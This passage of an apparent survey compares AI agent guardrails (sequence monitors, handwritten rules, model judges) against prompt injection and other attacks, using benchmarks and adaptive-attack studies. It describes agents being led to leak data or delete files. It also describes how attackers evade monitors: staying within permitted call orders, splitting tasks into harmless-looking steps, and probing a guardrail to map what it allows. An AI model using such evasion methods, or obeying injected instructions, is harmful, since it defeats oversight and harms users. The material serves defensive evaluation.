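Defenders have since reported better results. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns what each kind of program normally does, so a malicious program that copies another kind's activity can stand out more. Its performance stayed stable when its developers applied Goyal and colleagues' published attack to one dataset. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reports that accuracy fell modestly after 1,000 to 5,000 disguising connections were added, and that the detector could still pick out the malicious parts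 of the graph. However, both tests reused an attack designed for older systems.

Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026), in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, instead designed an attack for newer detectors that judge each program or file individually. Across four such detectors, the attack cut recall, the share of malicious items a detector finds, by 59% on average and to zero in the worst case. The false positive rate hardly changed, so an operator would have had little warning. The main tests assume an attacker who knows how the detector works. The study did not include the two detectors with the more encouraging results, which still lack a test against an attack designed for them.

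Handwritten rules have had similar problems. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection on individual computers, cites an analysis of public detection rules in which small changes to a command or a program's attributes evaded many of them. The survey concludes that neither learned nor rule-based detection was robust by construction in the settings researchers had evaluated. It also distinguishes mimicry, where the records are accurate but look normal, from attacks that delete or falsify records. Even a logically sound rule can produce a false conclusion if the record it uses is false.

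### Is an agent's behaviour as regular as a program's?

A program's code fixes the order of its calls, but an agent's model could in principle choose any tool at any step. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured how regular agents are in practice. They built an automaton from each of twelve public collections of traces. Each automaton has a starting state, one state for each type of step, and a transition for each pair of steps that occurred next to each other, except for most pairs that occurred only once. The method resembles that of Forrest and colleagues with a window of two.

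The automata had only 7 to 43 states, yet on average they accounted for at least 99.7% of each new trace. They also rejected at least 99.9% of traces whose steps the researchers had shuffled, so they were not accepting every sequence. In customer-service tasks, an automaton built from one model's traces covered 96–99% of the steps taken by other models. The task and the available tools seem to determine the order of steps more than the model does.

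Whole sequences are much less regular. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that, across 8,000 runs, four models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences on identical inputs. Such counts make agents look more erratic than they are, because one extra action makes a sequence count as different, as *GraphACM* (2026) points out.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models attempt each of 19 tasks ten times and compared the order in which they used tools, with a measure that allows for small differences. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average score was 0.87, or 0.79 when the request was ambiguous. Like `sendmail`, agents therefore keep a fairly stable order over short distances even though complete runs differ, and this is the similarity that matters most for learned sequence rules.

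This resemblance has limits. Cho and colleagues' 99.7% is an average over steps, so the share of sessions that would finish without an alarm could be lower. Their data also came from fixed sets of tasks, whereas an agent may receive a new kind of request at any time. A `sendmail` database goes out of date when somebody changes the program or its configuration. Cho and colleagues expect larger or less regular sets of actions to make their automata less compact and their estimates less reliable.

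Their automata also detected added steps more reliably than missing ones. They rejected 90–100% of traces with an extra step inserted, but for a telecom agent they rejected only 61% of traces with a step removed. This is a security weakness because a harmful session may skip a required step, such as checking the customer's identity. A temporal rule that explicitly requires the step would catch the omission.

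### How much the order of calls reveals

Regular behaviour is useful to a monitor only if harmful behaviour departs from it. Cho and colleagues tried to predict which runs would fail from how well each one fitted the automaton, and did no better than chance. This was a weak test because, unlike Forrest, they had built the automata from successful and failed runs together. But they also built separate automata for each outcome. For the customer-service agents, the two had identical structures, so learning only from successful runs would not have exposed the failures. For a coding agent, successful runs used only nine of the 25 states, and an unfamiliar step was informative about the outcome.

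Predictions improved when the researchers used not just the order of steps but also how often each state occurred, how long the messages were, how many errors appeared and how surprising each transition was. On a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, the score was 0.894, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of this tests deliberate disguise, and an attacker might be able to influence some of these features.

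The name of a tool call can leave out much of what the call does. Cho and colleagues sorted the coding agent's 175 commands into seven groups, including one for running code, so running a test and running a malicious program could count as the same step. Many agents have a general tool for shell commands, and its name gives almost no information about what a particular call will do. The name `open` is similarly uninformative in system-call monitoring, but an attacker there often needs other, rarer calls as well, while a single shell call can do everything the attacker wants.

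Arguments carry more of the meaning, but they also vary more. In Yagubyan's experiment, arguments scored only 0.69 for consistency, partly because the score counts two calls to different tools as having no arguments in common. Most of this variation was harmless. Agents worded searches or messages differently and succeeded just as often. A rule that required every argument to match an earlier run would block a lot of good work. Argument rules are more practical when they cover only the few values that determine the harm, such as an email's recipient, and not its wording.

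Statistical models of arguments, such as Kruegel and colleagues', are also less promising for agents. They detect strange text, and Hale's address looks like any other address. The second email is harmful because of whose address it is and where the agent got it. The nearest equivalent in the older monitors is the program location or call stack, which identifies where a call came from. Rules on the origin of data serve a similar purpose for agents.

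### What the attacker controls

Unlike injected code, a planted instruction works only through the model, which may ignore it, reorder the calls or stop to ask the user a question. A disguise that needs 128 precise calls would break easily, so the long trace in Wagner and Soto's experiment is a poor guide to what prompt injection can do.

But an attack on an agent rarely needs so much padding. The automaton for an airline's customer-service agent has 18 states. If a permitted route leads from one step to another, the shortest one has at most 16 steps in between, because it doesn't repeat a state. Some of those steps may be messages from the user, which the attacker can't supply. The ticket agent needs only a single `write_summary` call, which it would probably make anyway. Hale's attack is closer to Chen and colleagues' work than to the padded trace, because it keeps the normal order and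 changes only where the email goes.

The defenders' replies also apply poorly to AI agents. A takeover through a ticket begins with `read_ticket`, a call the agent makes all day, so the break-in leaves no unusual call for a sequence rule to catch. Differences between sites may also help less, because if the tools and the task largely determine the order of steps, an attacker who can use the same product could learn most of what another customer's monitor accepts. This is an inference from Cho and colleagues' results, which compare models, not customers.

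Primary Response could rely on a separate layer to stop code injection, but agents have no equally dependable layer against prompt injection. Guardrail designers therefore have to assume that some takeovers will succeed.

### How many calls there are to check

A busy program can make several million system calls in a short time. Forrest and colleagues left out the calls' arguments partly because their monitor had to keep up. Agents make far fewer calls. The harder tasks in Yagubyan's experiment took about three, and traces in Cho and colleagues' two collections from coding agents averaged 23 and 87 steps, including messages. A guardrail therefore has time to inspect every argument, look up account records and trace where each value came from. A slowdown of four to ten times matters little when the check takes a few milliseconds and the model takes seconds to write its next call.

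Short sessions also make padding easier to notice. Adding 128 steps would more than double the average trace in the longer of those two collections, but would be hard to notice among a mail server's millions of calls. A limit on session length would therefore block the kind of disguise Wagner and Soto found, but not one that needs only one extra call.

Short sessions have the disadvantage of providing less evidence. The mail-alias attack in the 1996 tests caused 24 mismatches, and its 0.3% mismatch rate implies a trace of roughly 1,600 calls. A monitor could wait for several mismatches before raising an alarm, and pH could start with a tiny delay and increase it. With an agent, the first unusual call may be the email that leaks a customer's file, and a short delay wouldn't stop it from being sent. The guardrail has to block that call or refer it to a person after a single mismatch, so it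 can't filter out isolated false alarms as pH did.

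## Tests with fixed sets of attacks

Developers usually test agent guardrails on fixed benchmarks, which are collections of tasks and attacks written in advance. The attacks don't change in response to the guardrail, so researchers can test several guardrails against the same ones. Most results so far come from preprints in which developers tested their own systems.

### What a fixed benchmark measures

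AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary multi-step tasks and plants instructions in the data it reads. A test modelled on the ticket agent would ask it to send the customer a summary of ticket 4417, with Hale's instruction hidden in the ticket. Software would then check separately whether the customer received the summary and whether Hale did.

Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers more kinds of attack. Dang describes it as having ten agent roles, more than 400 tools and five families of attack: direct injections, indirect injections, multi-step exfiltration (moving private data out over several calls), tampering with tools, and tampering with the agent's memory.

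The developers of several structural guardrails report very low attack success rates on these benchmarks, in figures that Narisetty and colleagues collected. Progent, which limits what the agent may do with each tool, cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. CaMeL, which plans the whole task before reading untrusted data, blocked every injection of the kinds it was designed to stop. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without it, and used two to three times as many tokens. Agent-Sentry, which combines learned patterns with a judge, stopped more than 96% of AgentDojo attacks and preserved up to 98% of the agent's usefulness, according to Sequeira and colleagues.

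These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different agents. In a rare independent test, Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent looked effective, reducing the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. This sixfold reduction is smaller than the fortyfold reduction in the developers' figures.

A low attack success rate on a fixed set shows only that a guardrail resists the attacks in that set. Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers had already mistaken this for resistance to attackers in general. Twelve earlier defences tried to make the model resist injections or to recognise malicious text. Most had near-zero reported attack success on fixed sets, but then failed against attackers who adapted.

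### Rules and judges on the same actions

In testing AgentTrust v2, Yang ran rules and judges on the same actions, which allows a direct comparison. Yang used three collections of actions. The first has 300 and was used for tuning. The second has 630 of similar kinds. The third has 189 and is the real test of unfamiliar cases, because Yang assembled it separately from the rules and filled it with harmful actions that resemble legitimate ones.

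A second annotator, who was not an author, labelled the 189 actions without seeing the original labels. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy in the table is the share of actions that received exactly the right verdict out of "allow", "warn", "review" and "block". A flagged action is a harmless one that received any verdict except "allow", and a missed action is a dangerous one that received "allow" or "warn".

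| Check | Accuracy | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Rules with additions | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

The percentages imply that the collection has 58 harmless and 87 dangerous actions, with the other 44 in between. The rules therefore missed 46 dangerous actions, while Opus missed four. A guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 46%, slightly below the rules. With this mix of labels, a kappa of 0.82 means that the two sets of human labels matched on roughly 88% of actions, and the best judges' scores came close to that rate.

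Three of Yang's four judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%, and the fourth, Haiku, scored 75.7%. Yang incorrectly writes that all four scored in the higher range. Haiku raised no false alarms but missed ten dangerous actions, compared with four or fewer for the three stronger judges. This conflicts with Yang's argument that even the weakest judge catches the attacks that rules miss, so stronger models only reduce false alarms.

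The row for rules with additions addresses the objection that Yang hadn't written enough rules. Yang used separate development examples to write more rules for cloud services, software containers and automated deployment, then tried them on the 189 actions. Accuracy stayed at 29% for databases, 50% for software packages and 59% for monitoring. Opus scored 86%, 80% and 78% in the same categories.

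Yang concludes from this that extra rules did not help against "semantic" threats, where harmful and harmless actions look alike. But two of the five categories Yang puts under that heading did improve, network traffic from 52% to 65% and build and deployment systems from 36% to 48%. Across the whole collection, the added rules caught 17 more dangerous actions without flagging any more harmless ones. The eight categories average about 24 actions each, so a change of 12 points is about three actions. The results support the narrower conclusion that the added rules helped in some categories but not others, and that the judges did much better in all of them.

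On familiar kinds of action, the rules did much better, scoring 95.4% on the 630 actions, while the judges alone scored between 76.2% and 91.0%. The best result came from letting a judge make the rules' verdict more severe when it was confident enough. With Sonnet as the judge, accuracy rose to 98.3%, and missed dangerous actions fell from about 21 to about three out of 344. The share of harmless actions flagged stayed at 2.1%. The combination scored at least 97.5% with any of the other three stronger models as judge, so the gain didn't depend on one model.

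The 95.4% probably makes the rules look better than they are. In the paper on AgentTrust's first version, Yang notes that the rules had already been patched when they were run on the 630 actions, and so doesn't present the result as a test on unseen cases. On the 189 unfamiliar actions, the same combination scored only about 78%, below the best judges alone, because a judge that can only escalate can't undo the rules' false alarms.

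None of these tests covers rules on action sequences. AgentTrust includes seven detectors for dangerous chains of actions, but each item in these collections is a single action, and Yang cleared the session history between items when re-running the rules. The tests compare judges with rules that match patterns in the text of one action.

### Rules and a judge enforcing the same policy

Kamath and colleagues compared temporal rules with a judge, basing both on the same written policy. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. They added 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as the details of someone else's order.

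They compared their own system, Agent-C, with two other guardrails. AgentSpec is an existing framework for handwritten rules, and the researchers translated the policy into its language. DynaGuard is an eight-billion-parameter judge that read the policy in English. These are the retail results with Qwen3-32B as the agent:

| Guardrail | Followed policy on harmless tasks | Completed harmless tasks within policy | Caused harm on forbidden tasks |
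|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

The judge made the agent follow the policy more often but stopped it from finishing most of its work. The harm rate was also higher than with no guardrail, although on 17 tasks the difference is only about one task per run. With DynaGuard in place, agents still looked up orders before authenticating the customer, and a temporal rule can require authentication first.

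Agent-C's design nearly guarantees its 100% compliance, since it releases only calls that satisfy its rules. Its results on forbidden tasks are more informative because the researchers scored harm against separate lists of malicious calls, although they also wrote those lists, the tasks and the rules. Agent-C allowed no harm with any of the five models, but each model faced only 34 forbidden tasks, too few to rule out a true harm rate as high as 10%.

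The rules also helped stronger agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm on 29.4% of the forbidden retail tasks without a guardrail and on none with Agent-C, while its success on harmless retail tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. For GPT-5, harm fell from 3.9% to zero and success rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. Success probably rose because a rejected call prompts the agent to do the missing step.

Agent-C and AgentSpec both use structural rules, but Agent-C's rules can look up stored records, such as who owns an order or how the customer paid. The gap between their results shows how much access to these records matters, though Agent-C did not lead in every test. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, the agent completed 38.7% with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C.

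These results are weaker evidence about intent checks in general, because DynaGuard is a small model and Kamath and colleagues used it to check compliance with a detailed policy, not whether an action served the customer's purpose. Rules are most likely to do well when a company has already written down what is allowed. DynaGuard was also no faster than Agent-C. Harmless tasks took an average of 494 seconds with DynaGuard, 480 with Agent-C and 333 with no guardrail.

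### Praetor and Aegis on Agent Security Bench

Dang compared Praetor, which learns permitted call orders and arguments from harmless traces, with Aegis, which scans each call for known dangerous patterns. The main test used three ASB roles with structured workflows: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. Dang ran 1,000 attempts from each attack family in each role. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the three roles.

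| Attack family | No guardrail | Aegis | Praetor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 86.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Indirect injection | 78.1% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Multi-step exfiltration | 89.5% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool tampering | 68.3% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Memory tampering | 72.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Average | 79.0% | 12.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Most of Praetor's advantage comes from one family of attacks, multi-step exfiltration. Without that family, the averages would be about 7.3% for Aegis and 2.8% for Praetor. The two systems also catch somewhat different attacks, so using both brought the average below 1%.

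The order of tool calls explains only part of the result. In customer service, 42% of the multi-step attempts failed because they ended with a tool that Praetor's automaton didn't contain. A plain list of permitted tools would have stopped those too. That share was 28% in database administration and 15% in operating-system automation. The remaining attempts used familiar tools in an unfamiliar order. Checks on arguments also mattered. When Dang switched off the test that compares text arguments with earlier ones, the success rate for tool tampering rose from 3.0% to 18.5%, three times the rate for Aegis.

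Praetor did worse in two roles with less predictable work. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% of the time against a research agent. Varied work produces a larger automaton that permits more routes. The research agent's automaton had 1,120 states, compared with 450 for customer service. Dang compares these rates with Aegis's average in the structured roles, but the comparison isn't like for like because the roles differ.

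How often Praetor makes harmless tasks fail is uncertain. Two of 100 failed, so the true rate could be anywhere between 0.2% and 7%. Training on 5,000 traces instead of 500 cut the failure rate to 0.2%, while attack success rose slightly, to 2.6%. The test design also has a weakness, because the harmless traces came from ToolBench, a separate collection of tool-use examples, while the attacks came from ASB. Some attacks may therefore have been easy to reject because the two collections differ in ordinary ways, such as which tools tend to appear together.

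Aegis looked much better in its own developers' tests. Yuan and colleagues report that it blocked all 48 attacks in a set they had compiled, including 11 SQL injections, 11 prompt injections and eight shell injections. Only two of the 48 involved sending data out. The attacks were based on documented techniques of the kind Aegis's patterns describe, so the result mostly confirms that the patterns work as intended. The developers acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants.

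The two papers may not have tested the same software. Dang gives a different code repository than the developers' paper does, and the papers also disagree about whether Aegis keeps a record of past behaviour. The 12.8% is therefore best read as the performance of a pattern scanner called Aegis, not as a direct contradiction of the developers' result.

### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

A scanner that examines one call at a time should do worst when no single call looks wrong. Dang made 200 sequences to expose this weakness, each with three harmless calls followed by a harmful one with valid syntax. In the structured roles, 94% of the attacks succeeded with no guardrail and 75% with Aegis, so Aegis stopped only about a fifth of those that would otherwise have worked. PromptArmor, a language model that looks for injected instructions in the agent's input, let 85% through.

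Praetor's performance on the same sequences depended on its window, the number of earlier calls it remembers in addition to the latest one:

| Window | Harmful sequences that succeeded | All ASB attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call | 100% | 15% | Not reported |
| 2 calls | 45% | 8.5% | Not reported |
| 3 calls | 0% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 calls | Not reported | 2.1% | 3.2% |
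| 5 calls | Not reported | 2.0% | 7.1% |

With a window of one call, Praetor stopped none of the sequences and did worse than Aegis on the whole benchmark. Windows longer than three calls added almost no protection but blocked more harmless work, so Dang chose three.

That window succeeded partly because of how the test was built. Every attack had exactly three calls before the harmful one. With a window of three, Praetor's state at that point covers the entire session, including the fact that nothing came before those calls. The harmful fourth call never follows that history in the harmless traces, so Praetor always blocks it. Dang therefore presents the sequences as a diagnosis of Aegis, not an evaluation of Praetor. An attack with more normal work before the harmful call would better test whether three calls are enough.

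The sequences also all end with a departure from normal order, but an attack like the second email to Hale can work without one. Dang roughly estimated how often harmful sequences fit the permitted order by attaching harmful endings to harmless beginnings in 1,000 combinations. Only 14 matched a route through the automaton, and the argument checks blocked all 14. With so few cases, the true rate at which such sequences get past the argument checks could be as high as 23%. The combinations came from existing attack templates, so the 1.4% match rate measures how often such attacks fit the permitted order by accident. An attacker who chose the order deliberately could expect to do better.

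### Tasks split into harmless-looking steps

Dishonest users can also split a harmful job into requests that each look innocent. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,653 such tasks for agents that use a computer's files and command line. Each task looks like routine debugging, evaluation or maintenance, but completing it causes harm, such as leaking data or giving an outsider lasting access.

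The researchers gave the steps to four guard models, small language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. None flagged more than 5% of the tasks after reading only the first step. After reading all the steps, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27.0%, and three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15.3% and 16.6%. The largest Qwen3Guard has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but did no better, so the researchers blamed the training data rather than the models' size.

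*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) offers an explanation for results like this. It says that developers have trained most guard models to recognise unsafe messages, but that judging an agent's session also requires checking whether each action fits the authority behind it and the source of the instruction. *PASTABench* (2026) adds that many guards treat each decision separately, and that some others give a verdict only after the session ends, when it is too late to stop anything.

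However, guard models are a weak stand-in for a full intent check. The ones Feng and colleagues tested read descriptions of the steps, not the agent's actual calls or their results. The benchmark also contains only harmful tasks, so it can't measure how many legitimate maintenance jobs the same models would flag. The researchers did have a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, read whole sessions and decide whether the agent had done harm, but they told it the attacker's objective, which a guardrail would not know.

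The agents themselves seldom detected the problem. In Claude Code, the harmful objective succeeded in 20.4% to 82.9% of tasks, depending on which open model ran the agent. Harm also became more common as sessions went on. For one coding model in an agent framework called IFlow, the judge found harm in 23% of tasks after the first step and 68% after the third, so checking only the opening request would miss most of the harm.

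### Chains of tools and reasoning about purpose

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tests reasoning about purpose more directly, using 483 generated chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call does harm. In its main example, a user asks the agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and then to delete all compressed files. Each request is reasonable alone, but together they leave no copy of the document.

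The attacker in this study is the user, or somebody with access to the user's account. A language model writes the chain of calls in advance, and software confirms that the calls work in a simulated environment. The agent then receives an invented conversation in which it has already carried out every call but the last. An attacker model asks for the final call, and can rephrase the request twice if the agent doesn't comply. Only the chains are fixed, so the first attempt is the closest to a test with fixed attacks.

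Across eight agents, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases on the first attempt and 91.2% by the third. The agents often performed the harmful action even without the chain. On 390 of the cases, a single request for the final action, with no earlier conversation, succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method.

Li and colleagues then added instructions that told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to think about purpose before acting. One version had the agent summarise what the user had been trying to achieve over the whole conversation, which lowered the attacks' first-attempt success rate from 87.4% to 79.3%. Another had the agent list who might be affected by a call and weigh the harms against the benefits. This lowered the first-attempt rate to 58.6%, but the rate rose to 86.7% by the third attempt. Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments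 gave the lowest rate by the third attempt, 78.1%, up from 68.5% on the first.

An agent can see the whole history, be told to reason about cumulative harm, and still approve most of these chains. Two features of the test limit how far this applies to guardrails. First, the same model did the work and judged it, with an invented record of its own cooperation to influence it, and the researchers tested neither a separate judge nor a sequence monitor. Second, the attacker is the user, so every call matches a request, which is when intent checks are weakest.

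The researchers also gave the attacker complete knowledge of the tools and data. In a version with real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to find the data itself, its success rate fell to 35.5% on 32 tasks. Without a prepared chain, the rate was 12.5%, so the chain made a larger relative difference with real tools.

A structural rule could stop some of these attacks without using any information about the user's purpose. For example, it could require a person's approval before the agent deletes files in bulk. That would catch the last step of the document example, but it would also interrupt honest clean-ups. A rule that tracked copies could require approval only when the agent is about to delete the last one. A cumulative rule of this kind worked well in Pandey and colleagues' calendar task. Nobody has yet reported running Praetor or Agent-C on the STAC chains, which would be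 the most relevant comparison here.

Another option is to look ahead, so that the guardrail can intervene before the last call. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which one small model generated three possible versions of the agent's next two actions and then judged them. This added about 6.7 seconds to each step, which took the agent 3.9 seconds on its own. The paper instead proposes a system that checks the agent's internal activations for signs of a turn towards harm. This system added between 0.14 and 0.56 seconds, but it works only for operators who can access those activations.

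## Tests with attackers who adapt to the check

A real attacker can learn from failure and change the attack, which a fixed benchmark doesn't capture. If the summary of ticket 4417 never arrived, Hale could open another ticket, phrase the instruction differently and keep trying. Adaptive tests measure how well a defence works against attackers who do this.

### Knowledge, feedback and number of tries

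The difficulty of an adaptive test depends on what the attacker knows about the defence, what it learns from each failure and how often it may try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access to the model. An attacker with full access can inspect the model's internals and calculate how a change to the input would affect the output. At the second level, the attacker sees only the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, and at the third, only the finished output. They also give the attacker a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much computation that would take.

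Most adaptive attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes several injections, scores each by its effect, and uses the most promising ones to write the next batch. Detailed feedback makes this search easier. If a detector reports that the suspicion score for Hale's message has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7, Hale knows the last change helped. Hale would learn much less from a response that only said "blocked".

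An adaptive attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, because the same model can look fairly safe or very unsafe depending on how persistent the attacker is. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, working as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures for ten and 100 attempts would be about 38% and 99%. The slower rise suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others.

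An adaptive attacker can always use the fixed attacks, so a competent one should succeed at least as often as those attacks do on the same cases. When an adaptive attack succeeds less often, it was most likely weak.

### Twelve defences that failed

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in four ways. They used mathematical optimisation of the text, an attacker model trained on its own successes, a search in which a language model kept rewriting the best attempts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although fixed attacks had almost never succeeded against them.

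Some of the 12 defences protect chatbots against users who want forbidden text, which has little to do with tool calls. The table shows the ones most relevant to agents.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the agent can tell which parts to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
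| MetaSecAlign | Trains the agent's model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text for injections with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text for injections with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's calls with those of a second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On fixed attacks, the rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

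MELON comes closest to an intent check, because it is meant to identify whose instruction the agent is following. It runs the agent a second time with the tools' results and an instruction to summarise them, but without the user's request. If this run also tries to email Hale, the instruction to do so must have come from the ticket. The method works only if an injection affects both runs in the same way. Some injections happened to work only in the real run, even when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and an attacker who knew the design could aim for that result.

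None of the 12 defences was a fixed rule on tool calls, although CaMeL and Progent had both appeared earlier that year, and none asked a judge whether a proposed call served the user's request. The results therefore don't directly test either kind of check. They are more worrying for judges than for rules, because judges are also language models and often read text that an attacker wrote. The detectors' failures suggest that a judge shouldn't rely on how suspicious a text looks, since many of the successful injections looked harmless. Detectors that flagged such text would also flag much legitimate text.

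Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. An automated attack alone is therefore a fairly limited test of a defence.

### Which defences get worse when attacks adapt

He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, using seven existing defences. For each defence, they took the most successful attack of each type. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the average success rate of these attacks was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a difference of 20.1 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the difference was 11.5 points.

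The two figures come from different cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but could afford to run the adaptive ones on only 40, and they chose those 40 because the undefended agent was vulnerable to them. Easier cases could therefore account for some of the rise. Averages over all the attacks, and not just the worst one, help to show how much. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

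| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Trained to check its own calls | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Fixed and adaptive attacks succeeded about equally often when there was no defence, so easier test cases probably don't explain why adaptive attacks did much better against some defences. Those were mostly the defences that looked best against fixed attacks. PIGuard, for example, seemed to stop nearly all fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded about as often with it as with no defence.

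The last row shows the agent that He and colleagues trained to justify its calls from the user's request. Hale can keep rewording the ticket but can't change what the employee asked for, so the request is a more stable reference point than the wording of an injection. No adaptive attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time against the Qwen3-4B version or 5.0% against the Llama version. However, 7.5% is only three cases out of 40, so the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

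In the preliminary comparison, reasoning about the request by itself cut the success of fixed attacks by more than three-quarters, but lowered the success rate of an adaptive search only from 40.0% to 27.5%. Training on a wider range of attacks also helped. The same search succeeded 50.0% of the time after training on fixed attacks alone, 17.5% after training on a varied set of generated attacks, and 7.5% after the full method, which added the reasoning and separate rewards for security and for finishing the task.

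Getting varied attacks from an automated attacker took deliberate effort. When He and colleagues rewarded an attacker model only for success, its attacks settled on two templates. Training an agent on these attacks raised the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive test whose attacker keeps repeating one idea can similarly miss an agent's weakness to other attacks.

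This is encouraging evidence for checks of purpose, but it comes from the developers' own test of an agent that checks itself. A separate judge might not have been trained against attacks designed to fool it.

### Progent and a single adaptive attack

Very few researchers have tested structural rules against adaptive attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues included one such attack in their test of Progent. Progent's enforcement is fixed, but the language model that writes its rules can widen them after reading a tool's results. The researchers targeted that model with an injection that presented the harmful action as a routine step somebody had already approved, hoping the model would add permission for it.

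| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The agent ignored the injections in the office tasks even with no defence, so those tasks add nothing to the comparison. Without them, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

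The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests it was a weak attack. The researchers suspect that making the instruction sound routine also made the agent less likely to follow it, but they didn't check this by trying the same injection on an undefended agent. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, was also weak and may fail to carry out an attack that a more capable agent would complete.

The attack was adaptive only in that its writers knew how Progent worked. They used a single template and didn't revise it when it failed. They ran the whole test three times with very similar results, but this shows only that the same injections repeatedly produce similar outcomes. Progent's developers had tested several attacks on the same component, with the larger model GPT-4o, and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

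None of the attacks in the new test was restricted to tools and arguments that Progent already allowed. An attack with that restriction would be the closest equivalent to the disguised sequence that Wagner and Soto constructed in 2002, and it is the attack that matters most for a fixed rule. The results so far could mean that Progent is robust or that nobody has attacked it properly.

When the researchers turned Progent on in this setting, the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

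### Why Praetor depends on its argument guards

Dang tested Praetor against a more powerful attacker, assumed to be able to make the agent propose any call. The tests therefore measure the guardrail regardless of whether the agent obeys an injection.

In one test, the attacker had copies of some of the harmless traces that Praetor had learned from. Attacks on the customer-service agent never succeeded when the attacker had 10% of the traces, but they succeeded 0.3% of the time when it had 50% and 0.8% of the time when it had 90%.

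In another test, the attacker could submit calls and learn whether Praetor allowed or blocked them. A blocked call doesn't change Praetor's state, so the attacker can try one tool after another. With 100 queries per state, the attacker discovered 88% of the permitted transitions, including those to every high-value tool, such as `send_email`. It then searched for harmful arguments that Praetor would accept, with up to 100 queries for each of 1,000 targets. Only 1.2% of the attacks succeeded, because the argument guards rejected about 98% of the attempts.

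The limit of 100 queries applied separately to each state, so it is less strict than it sounds. Mapping all 450 states of the customer-service automaton at 100 queries each would take 45,000 queries. An attacker would need to explore only one useful route, but a live system might detect even a few hundred blocked calls.

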